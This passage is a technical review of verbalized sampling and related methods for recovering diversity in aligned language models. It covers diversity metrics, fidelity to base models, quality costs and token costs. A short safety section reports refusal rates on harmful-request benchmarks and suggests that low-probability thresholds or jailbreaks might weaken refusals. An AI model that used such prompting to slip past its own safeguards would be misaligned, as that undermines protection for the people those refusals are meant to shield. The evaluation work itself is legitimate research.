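$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \log q_i\Big), \qquad q_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

Dividing by the total removes information about distance, so closely grouped answers can have as high an effective rank as widely spread ones. All five rewordings raised both measures, within single models and in the pooled answers. The poet prompt had the largest effect, and its answers were about a quarter shorter than usual, so length does not explain the gain.

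| Measure | Ordinary request | Poet prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, answers of one model | 17.4 | 28.9 |
| Effective rank, all models pooled | 43.7 | 120.2 |
| Average dissimilarity, all models pooled | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Share of the commonest idea | 48% | 34% |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.99 |

The last two rows use Claude Fable 5's labels for 100 answers per topic and include only answers it could assign to a common idea. It labelled answers to two of the five rewordings. The instruction to avoid the usual metaphor gave nearly the same results as the poet prompt, with an effective number of 3.97. Neither increase in the number of ideas was statistically significant.

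The effective rank therefore nearly tripled, with little sign of more ideas. The topic "time" shows how this can happen. It had the second-fewest ideas of the 12 topics by the labels, but was one of the two most diverse by effective rank. Most of its answers were close to the river metaphor, and the small differences between them pointed in many directions. Average dissimilarity is less prone to this problem, and it rose by only 30%.

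The count of ideas has the opposite weakness. Schaeffer and colleagues kept an idea only if at least 10 of the 100 answers expressed it, so no topic could have more than ten ideas. If 40 answers compared time to a river and the other 60 each used a different metaphor, the count would be one, but the effective number would be about 23. The share of answers outside any common idea rose from 20% to around 40% with the two rewordings. The additional answers could express many rare new ideas or just be hard to classify, and Schaeffer and colleagues say they can't tell which with their method.

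The experiment shows that rewording the prompt makes the favourite idea less dominant. But it didn't make the models differ more from one another, at least by average dissimilarity. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared each model's average answer with the others', four of the five rewordings brought the models slightly closer together. A user who asks several assistants for a startling metaphor may still get similar ones.

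Other work suggests that embedding scores partly reflect wording. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.71 to 0.78 between these scores and the proportion of distinct words in the answers, although new ideas also bring new words. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a test by Tevet and Berant in which embedding similarity was the best automatic measure of variety in content but did worse than human raters. It became less accurate when it could no longer rely on variety in wording.

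Human ratings provide some evidence that the variety from verbalized sampling is real. Zhang and colleagues asked people to rate pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), judging stories by plot and jokes by set-up and punchline. Jokes scored 1.83 with direct prompts, 2.93 with list prompts and 3.01 with verbalized sampling. Stories scored 2.74, 2.76 and 3.06, respectively. The gain for jokes is too large to reflect only differences in wording, and list prompts achieve most of it.

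### Equal scores, different answers

Even a real increase in ideas leaves open whether they are the base model's. Diversity scores measure the spread of a set of answers without comparing the answers with anything else. Fidelity, the match with a reference distribution, needs a different measure. One option is the overlap between two distributions $p$ and $q$:

$$\text{overlap} = \sum_y \min\big(p(y),\, q(y)\big)$$

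The overlap between two distributions is one minus their total variation distance. It equals 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no answer in common. The four coffee jokes show how little spread and overlap are related. The base model generates jokes A to D with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and never generates jokes E to H.

| Source of the jokes | Effective number of jokes | Overlap with the base model |
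|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.6 | 100% |
| A to D, equally often | 4 | 80% |
| A to D, with the probabilities reversed | 3.6 | 60% |
| Collapsed model, mostly A | 1.5 | 53% |
| E to H, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 | 3.6 | 0% |

The outputs in the last row are exactly as diverse as the base model's but include none of the same jokes. The collapsed model's outputs are much less varied, yet they overlap with the base model's by more than half because the joke it repeats is also common in the base model's outputs.

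Zhang and colleagues report that verbalized sampling retained 66.8% of the base model's diversity when Tulu 3 wrote poems after DPO. That percentage is the ratio of two diversity scores, 30% and 45%. They describe the result as recovering the base model's diversity, which is accurate for the amount of diversity, but neither score measures whether the poems resemble those the base model would write.

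The bound that Skobelev and colleagues proved implies that a model that matches its target closely enough must also have about the right amount of variety. But a model can have the right amount of variety without matching its target, as jokes E to H show.

A model can also be too varied. On programming problems, one model that Skobelev and colleagues tested started with a collision ratio of 0.74, meaning that two of its programs were on average 26% less similar than two programs written by people. Increasing that model's diversity would improve its score but move it further from the human level of variety.

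### Stated probabilities and generated answers

The best evidence for fidelity is the earlier test on US states. Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities, averaged over ten replies, had a KL divergence of only 0.12 from the corpus frequencies. But the same model answered "California" in 95% of direct calls, so it could state roughly the right frequencies without answering in those proportions.

Users get answers in the stated proportions only if a program uses those numbers to draw from the list. In their larger test, which had 40 questions, Zhang and colleagues instead counted the answers in the lists, which had 20 each. If all 20 answers in each list were different, no answer could make up more than 5% of the total, even if it accounted for 10% of the mentions in the corpus.

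For Claude 4 Sonnet, the average KL divergence from the corpus in that test was 3.63 with verbalized sampling and 4.01 with a plain list. These values are not directly comparable with 0.12, because the questions differ and the model gave only some of the possible answers. Still, they show that the close match on states does not carry over to the answers users would get with the standard prompt.

The stated probabilities may also reflect general knowledge, such as the fact that people write about New York far more often than about Wyoming. Jang and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o showed that a model can describe a distribution accurately and still sample from it badly, so accurate stated probabilities aren't evidence that the process for choosing a single answer has changed.

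A better test would use a question on which the base model's output distribution differs from what people would expect, such as the one in Ansari's number experiment. Asked for a random number from 1 to 30, the base version of Qwen3 1.7B gives 17 with a probability of 18%, compared with 3.3% in a fair draw. If verbalized sampling recovers the base distribution, the aligned version should output a probability near 18% for 17. If the aligned version instead uses general knowledge about random numbers, it should output about 3% for every number.

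Zhang and colleagues ran a related test, though it can't separate these explanations. They asked models to roll a six-sided die and collected 600 rolls for each prompt, with five rolls per reply for list prompts and verbalized sampling. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the faces came up as follows.

| Prompt | Range of counts for the six faces | KL divergence from a fair die |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 to 297 | 0.753 |
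| List | 3 to 120 | 0.159 |
| Verbalized sampling | 70 to 120 | 0.014 |

With the list prompt, five faces appeared 117 to 120 times each and the sixth only 3 times. This would happen if each of the 120 replies listed five different faces and nearly always left out the same one. Five rolls of a fair die are all different only 9% of the time, so these lists have the same shortage of repeats that West and Potts found in lists of ten numbers.

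Verbalized sampling came much closer to a fair die than direct prompts did. Its KL divergence, averaged over all the models, was 0.027, compared with 0.058 for the list prompt and 0.926 for direct prompts. A fair die rolled 600 times would have a divergence of about 0.004 by chance.

Uniform die rolls don't show that a method has recovered the base model's distribution. It is common knowledge that the six faces of a fair die are equally likely, so a model can target that distribution without recovering anything from pretraining. Base models are also biased towards some answers, such as the number 7 in West and Potts's test, and a method that restored a base model's distribution would restore these biases too.

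### How much of a base model's score is drift

The base model's diversity score is a doubtful target if part of it comes from off-topic text, which embedding scores count as variety. A base model continues documents and has no training in following requests, so it may start a poem and drift into a biography of the poet or an advertisement for a book.

The evidence on quality suggests that the problem is serious for some tasks. On HumanEval, nine tenths of the diversity that Olmo 3 lost came from programs that did not work. In the test by Wang and colleagues, the base version of Llama 3 8B was much more varied than the aligned version but got far lower ratings for quality. Neither result shows how much of the text in poems or stories is off-topic, because HumanEval tests only code and a low rating can reflect plain writing as well as drift.

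According to *The Alignment Tax* (2026), the variety in answers from the Qwen3 14B base model reflects real diversity in the model's knowledge. The paper compares this model with its instruction-tuned version on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Ten answers from the base model fell into 9.3 groups on average, and ten from the tuned model into 3.6. The paper reports that inspection showed the base answers were "factually meaningful (not random text)."

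The grouping rule weakens this conclusion because it compares two-word sequences, so it can count two answers as different when they make the same claim in different words. Most of the questions also have few correct answers, so nine groups of answers to one of them probably include many rewordings or many errors, neither of which is the diversity users want to recover. The inspection suggests that the base model's answers were meaningful, but they could still be false or irrelevant.

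A rough calculation shows how much drift could matter for the poems by Tulu 3. Zhang and colleagues used the same embedding model as Jiang and colleagues, for which unrelated texts have a similarity of about 0.11. Suppose the base model's on-topic poems are exactly as varied as those from verbalized sampling, with a semantic diversity of 30%, and that a fraction $f$ of its texts has drifted to unrelated subjects. The score for all the texts together is then

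$$D = 0.30\,(1-f)^2 + 0.89\,\big(1-(1-f)^2\big)$$

because a pair is on topic only if both texts are. With $f$ at 14%, the result is 45%, which is the base model's actual score. If one text in seven had drifted, verbalized sampling would already have recovered all the useful diversity and not two thirds of it. Nobody has published the real fraction for these poems. If it is close to zero, a third of the variety is still missing.

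### What would settle it

Settling the dispute over *Artificial Hivemind* requires human answers to the same requests. People, too, may usually compare time to a river, since the metaphor goes back at least to Heraclitus. If they do so as often as the models do, the models are faithfully reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect such answers for three requests, but left the data out because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. To collect credible data, researchers would need to verify that a person wrote each answer.

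Zhang and colleagues had real human data for the conversations about donating to charity. They compared simulated donations with real ones by measuring the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The average gap fell from 0.39 with direct prompts to 0.29 with a list and 0.20 with verbalized sampling. Verbalized sampling thus made the simulated group more like the real one, but it barely improved predictions of what a particular person would give. The average error for individual conversations fell only from 0.65 to 0.63.

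To tell whether a method recovers the variety that post-training suppressed, researchers need to compare answers from the base and aligned versions of the same model, because human answers would not show this. The public checkpoints of Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 make the comparison possible.

1. Collect several hundred answers to a request from the base model, remove those that do not answer it, and label the rest by idea. For metaphors, the label could be the thing to which time is compared.
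2. Split these answers into two random halves and compute the overlap between them. Sampling error keeps this below 100%, so it serves as the highest score a method could be expected to reach.
3. Collect the same number of answers from the aligned model with direct prompts, list prompts and verbalized sampling, drawing from the last according to the stated probabilities. Compute the overlap of each set with the base model's answers.
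4. Repeat the comparison with a base model from another family. If the aligned model's answers overlap with the unrelated base model just as much, the prompt has produced common ideas that any model might offer and has not restored anything specific to its own base model.

The hardest part may be choosing how to prompt the base model. A base model usually needs worked examples or the opening of a document, and its outputs depend on which it gets. A researcher should therefore try several prompts and also measure how much their outputs overlap with each other. If two reasonable prompts lead the same base model to very different jokes about coffee, there is no single base distribution to recover.

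## What the added diversity costs in quality, accuracy and computation

Five different jokes about coffee are of little use if four are bad, and a model takes longer to write five than one. Most of the evidence on these drawbacks comes from Zhang and colleagues, who measured both the quality and the diversity of verbalized sampling's outputs in the same experiments.

### How a judge model scored the writing

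The language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored poems and stories against a published rubric for creative writing, and jokes against one for humour. The table gives its average scores across nine models for poems and stories and ten for jokes.

| Method | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 61.9 | 59.3 | 84.0 |
| Direct prompt with step-by-step reasoning | 63.4 | 58.7 | 82.2 |
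| List prompt | 61.2 | 56.9 | 82.8 |
| Verbalized sampling | 61.0 | 56.5 | 82.8 |
| Verbalized sampling, chain-of-thought variant | 64.7 | 57.4 | 83.0 |
| Verbalized sampling, multi-turn variant | 66.4 | 59.0 | 81.7 |

Standard verbalized sampling lowered the score by about one point for poems and jokes and by nearly three for stories. The list prompt lowered it by almost as much, so most of the loss seems to come from writing several answers in one reply and not from adding probabilities. (For jokes, the list prompt's scores for individual models average 83.9, not the 82.8 in the paper's chart, so the probabilities may cost a point there.)

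The two variants scored higher than the direct prompt only for poems. Part of the chain-of-thought variant's gain probably comes from the reasoning itself, which also raised the direct prompt's score by 1.5 points.

Zhang and colleagues report that larger models lose less quality. On poems, standard verbalized sampling lowered quality by an average of 4.3 points in the two smaller models they compared and 2.7 points in the two larger ones. The individual models' changes from the direct prompt follow size less consistently.

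| Model | List prompt | Verbalized sampling | Chain-of-thought variant | Multi-turn variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | −1.5 | −4.6 | −3.3 | +0.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | −3.0 | −4.9 | −8.1 | +1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2.8 | −3.8 | +6.6 | +1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.8 | −0.6 | +7.8 | +9.0 |

On poems, the larger Gemini model lost less quality than the smaller one, but GPT-4.1 lost slightly more than its smaller version. On stories, the larger model lost less in both families. The chain-of-thought variant helped both Gemini models and hurt both GPT models, so its effect depended more on a model's family than on its size.

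The judge was also one of the models tested. Verbalized sampling raised the score for its own poems by 9.1 points, more than for any other model's. This is not clear evidence of bias, because a preference for its own writing would also have raised its score with the direct prompt. But without that model, the average drop in poem scores grows from 0.9 to 2.1 points.

A judge model may also favor familiar text, as Zhang and colleagues say human raters do. It would then give lower scores to unusual poems that some readers would enjoy, and the scores would overstate the loss of quality. Human ratings of quality would be needed to settle this.

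### What the human raters judged

The paper claims that verbalized sampling "improves human evaluation scores by 25.7%", but the raters judged diversity, not quality. The figure matches the result for poems, where the average rating rose from 1.90 with direct prompts to 2.39 on a four-point scale. A list prompt scored 2.07.

A percentage gain is hard to interpret on a scale that starts at 1. Measured from 1 rather than 0, the same change is a gain of 54%. The poems also came from a single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and raters saw only the first two stanzas of each. Raters agreed less about poems (an agreement score of 0.54) than about stories (0.87) or jokes (0.86).

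### Wrong answers and harmful answers

On the 40 questions with known answers, such as "Name a US state", the accuracy of direct prompts rounded to 100%. With verbalized sampling, 96% of answers were right, and coverage rose from 10% to 67%. The list prompt was also 96% accurate. Four errors in 100 answers seem a small loss for this much coverage, and a program can filter them out if it has a list of valid answers. Precision generally fell further when Zhang and colleagues asked for less probable answers by lowering the probability threshold in the prompt.

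The factual test of verbalized sampling used 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short questions with one correct answer each. Every method produced five answers per question. The main answer was the one with the highest stated probability, or the first one if no probabilities were given. Averaged over nine models, the main answer was right for 31.0% of questions with direct prompts and 32.9% with verbalized sampling. At least one of the five answers was right for 43.0% of questions with direct prompts and 44.8% with verbalized sampling. The chain-of-thought variant of verbalized sampling raised the main answer's accuracy to 34.8%, but direct prompts with step-by-step reasoning did nearly as well, at 34.2%.

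So the prompt doesn't seem to make a model's most probable answer less accurate on average. Qwen3-235B's accuracy fell from 41.6% to 38.1%, but with only 300 questions, that drop could be due to chance. The test always takes the most probable answer, though, whereas a program designed for variety picks among all five. If the five answers to a factual question all differ, at most one can be right, so a uniform random choice would be right for only about 9% of questions. Drawing according to the stated probabilities would usually be more accurate than that, but less accurate than always taking the most probable answer. The test also doesn't cover factual errors in longer texts, such as essays.

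To test safety, Zhang and colleagues sent six models 353 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. The models refused 98.2% of them with direct prompts, 97.2% with a list prompt and 97.5% with verbalized sampling. On average, each model failed to refuse about 6 requests with direct prompts and 9 with verbalized sampling, a difference within the reported spread. When asked for the quickest way to start a forest fire in California's redwoods, one model gave several refusals in different words.

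Zhang and colleagues don't report refusal rates for prompts with a probability threshold. These rates are worth testing separately, because a refusal is the most likely response to a harmful request, and the threshold is an instruction to give unlikely responses. They also don't report combining the method with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

### Adding a higher temperature

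A higher temperature can add variety without extra tokens, so it might replace verbalized sampling or add to it. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write poems with a direct prompt, a list prompt and verbalized sampling, at temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4 in steps of 0.2. They plotted quality against diversity for each combination.

Verbalized sampling gave the best trade-off on both models, and changing the temperature improved it further. We would expect the two methods to complement each other in this way if the prompt mainly changes which answers appear in the list and the temperature adds variation between calls. For GPT-4.1, however, semantic diversity stayed between roughly 10% and 20% across all prompts and temperatures. The temperatures tested were also well below the 2 and 3 used in the tests of min-p.

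The quality scores from the temperature test don't match those from the main experiment. In the temperature test, Gemini 2.5 Flash's poems always averaged between about 63 and 64, whatever the prompt. In the main experiment, at a temperature of 0.7, they averaged 55.4 with a direct prompt and 51.6 with verbalized sampling. The two experiments must have differed in their poems or their scoring, so finding almost no quality loss in the temperature test is not strong evidence that verbalized sampling causes none.

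Zhang and colleagues also tried verbalized sampling with top-p and min-p, and it again had the best trade-off between diversity and quality. They report that raising the min-p threshold from 0 to 0.1 increased diversity and lowered quality, which is strange because a stricter cutoff should do the opposite.

### Long lists and long answers

When Zhang and colleagues raised the number of answers per call from 1 to 20 for poems, diversity increased and quality fell.

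Liu and colleagues found the same trade-off across their 18 open models. They compared asking for one answer per call with asking for as many answers as possible, and collected 50 answers per question with each method. For a randomly chosen model, asking for the long list raised the number of distinct answers from 13.7 to 27.8 but lowered average quality from 4.9 to 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. Within a list, later answers were worse and more uneven than earlier ones.

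Quality probably falls partly because each new answer has to differ from those already on the list, so the model uses up its better ideas first. The answers also get shorter. On a second set of questions, their average length fell by about two thirds. Some of the measured loss in quality may be due to length alone, because the scores came from a reward model, and reward models can favour longer text.

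Long answers are a further problem because all of them must fit into one reply. Zhang and colleagues limited replies to 8,192 tokens. A list of five answers leaves about 1,600 tokens, or roughly 1,200 words, for each, so five 2,000-word essays would not fit. A list of twenty leaves about 400 tokens for each.

### Counting only the good answers

Higher diversity often comes with lower quality, so some researchers combine the two in a single measure. The choice of measure can change which method looks better. Suppose a direct prompt returns the same joke five times, with a quality of 8 out of 10, and a list prompt returns five different jokes with qualities of 7, 6, 6, 5 and 5. Which prompt scores higher depends on how much weight the measure gives to diversity.

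| Measure | Direct prompt | List prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct jokes | 1 | 5 |
| Average quality | 8 | 5.8 |
| Total quality of the distinct jokes | 8 | 29 |
| The same total, with each later joke worth 20% less | 8 | 20.2 |
| Distinct jokes with a quality of at least 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Distinct jokes with a quality of at least 8 | 1 | 0 |

The third measure resembles the diversity coverage that Liu and colleagues use. The fourth follows the idea behind NoveltyBench's score, which gives less weight to later answers because users lose patience. The last two count only answers above a quality threshold, as in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025), which calls the result effective semantic diversity.

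That paper finds that applying a quality threshold can reverse the usual ranking of models by diversity. Preference-trained models, especially those trained with reinforcement learning, often had less raw diversity than base models or models with only supervised fine-tuning, but they had more diversity among answers that were good enough. A base model that writes ten different jokes, two of them usable, offers less choice than an aligned model that writes four different usable jokes.

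This result, like the errors in Olmo 3's base programs, weakens the case for treating the base model's raw diversity as the target. The collapse may still be harmful, because an aligned model can beat its base model and still repeat itself far more than it needs to. The ranking also depends on the threshold. The higher it is, the more it favours consistent models over varied ones. The paper used tasks that can be evaluated automatically, so its result may not carry over to poems or jokes, where quality is largely a matter of taste.

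Verbalized sampling scored higher than a list prompt in the human ratings of diversity, but it does less well when quality counts too. Liu and colleagues compared it with a plain list on NoveltyBench's hand-picked questions, asking for all possible answers each time. After 50 answers, the plain list had a diversity coverage of 11.0% with GPT-4o and 10.0% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Adding a request for probabilities lowered these figures to 8.7% and 9.2%. All four figures are low because the maximum assumes 200 distinct answers of top quality. The two methods were about equal when the instructions were in the system prompt, as in the ready-made prompt by Zhang and colleagues.

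Liu and colleagues asked for every possible answer instead of the recommended five, so their comparison doesn't test the recommended settings. It does suggest that, when quality is taken into account, having the model state probabilities adds little benefit over asking for a long list alone.

### The cost in tokens

Let a request have $p$ tokens and an answer $a$ tokens. Verbalized sampling adds $s$ tokens of instructions and about $o$ tokens per answer for the formatting and the probability. The totals are

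$$\text{five direct calls: } 5(p + a), \qquad \text{one verbalized call: } p + s + 5(a + o)$$

The table uses rough estimates for the standard prompt, $s = 120$ and $o = 15$. Each cell gives the number of input tokens, then the number of output tokens.

| Task | One direct call | Five direct calls | One verbalized call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke ($p$ = 10, $a$ = 20) | 10 / 20 | 50 / 100 | 130 / 175 |
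| Short story ($p$ = 20, $a$ = 500) | 20 / 500 | 100 / 2,500 | 140 / 2,575 |
| Question about a long document ($p$ = 5,000, $a$ = 200) | 5,000 / 200 | 25,000 / 1,000 | 5,120 / 1,075 |

When a user wants only one story, a verbalized call generates about five times as much text as a direct call, and the user discards four fifths of it. For a joke, the formatting raises the factor to nearly nine, though the total is still tiny. When a user wants five stories, one verbalized call generates about as much text as five direct calls. For questions about a long document, the verbalized call takes much less computation than five direct ones because the model reads the document only once.

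Five direct calls may also return the same joke five times. They would then use 100 output tokens for one joke, while the verbalized call uses 35 for each of its five jokes.

Asking for a list of answers also takes longer than making separate calls in parallel. Five parallel calls take little longer than one, but a model writes a list one token at a time, and a program that draws from the list has to wait for the last answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that latency and token use may rule out the method in some applications. They say they controlled for computation, but they held the number of answers equal rather than the amount of computation.

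The multi-turn variant, which had the best scores for poems, takes more computation because the model processes the conversation again at every turn. Collecting 30 answers in six turns of five means processing 5, 10, 15, 20 and then 25 earlier answers, which adds 75 answers' worth of input. Providers can reduce this computation by storing the processed text between turns.

### Keeping the whole list or only one answer

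These drawbacks are easiest to justify when the user keeps every answer, as in brainstorming or when a model writes training data for another model. Zhang and colleagues tested the training-data use on competition mathematics. They had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write 1,000 problems with each prompting method, five per call for the list methods. Qwen3-32B then wrote the solutions, and they fine-tuned three smaller Qwen models on each set. The table shows the average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

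| Training problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 32.8% |
| Direct prompt | 30.6% |
| List prompt | 34.3% |
| Verbalized sampling | 36.1% |
| Verbalized sampling, chain-of-thought variant | 36.9% |
| Verbalized sampling, multi-turn variant | 37.5% |

Fine-tuning on problems from the direct prompt made the models worse on average, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to mode collapse. Simply asking for lists accounts for two thirds of the improvement from the direct prompt to standard verbalized sampling. The remaining gain is small but consistent. Verbalized sampling beat the list prompt by 0.3 to 3.4 points in all six combinations of problem-generating model and fine-tuned model. Even a small gain is probably worth the extra tokens when a developer can generate the training problems once and reuse them.

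Variety helped here, although some of the problems were faulty. One of the paper's nine printed examples requires a line from corner A of a triangle that bisects the angle at corner C, which is impossible. A developer could probably gain more by filtering out such problems.

In a second experiment, GPT-4.1 had to write convincing but wrong solutions to school-level maths problems. Such solutions are useful as negative examples in training. Only 34% of its solutions were wrong with a direct prompt, compared with 74% with verbalized sampling. Adding 1,000 of the solutions from verbalized sampling to a training set of 1,000 correct ones raised a model's accuracy on GSM8K from 34.1% to 36.6%, a gain too small to rule out chance.

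Verbalized sampling takes more computation in simulated conversations because the program discards all but one candidate at every turn. A conversation with ten simulated replies may require generating fifty. Zhang and colleagues skipped the more elaborate variants in their donation experiment because of the cost. Verbalized sampling brought the simulated donations closer to real ones, which may justify the extra computation for researchers who study groups of people. But it made the wording slightly less realistic. The simulated speakers wrote at a school grade level of 5.1 with direct prompts and 5.2 to 5.4 with verbalized sampling, while real participants wrote at 3.6.

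For a factual question, a list of alternatives mostly adds wrong answers, and a direct prompt takes less computation. A direct prompt also suits most everyday requests for a single summary or email, unless the first version disappoints. With a small model, the loss of quality may outweigh the added variety. For example, the quality score for GPT-4.1 mini's stories fell from 50.1 to 43.4 with verbalized sampling.

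Someone who wants one long, unusual text can avoid most of the extra computation by choosing among short outlines before generating the full text. For a story, the model can list five one-sentence plots with probabilities, a program can draw one, and the model can write only that story. Five plots of 30 tokens and one story of 2,000 tokens take a little over 2,200 tokens with the formatting, compared with more than 10,000 for five full stories. Zhang and colleagues used a similar method for pictures. They asked for varied captions of an astronaut on a horse and had an image generator draw them, and the results ranged from a storybook watercolour to a baroque oil painting.
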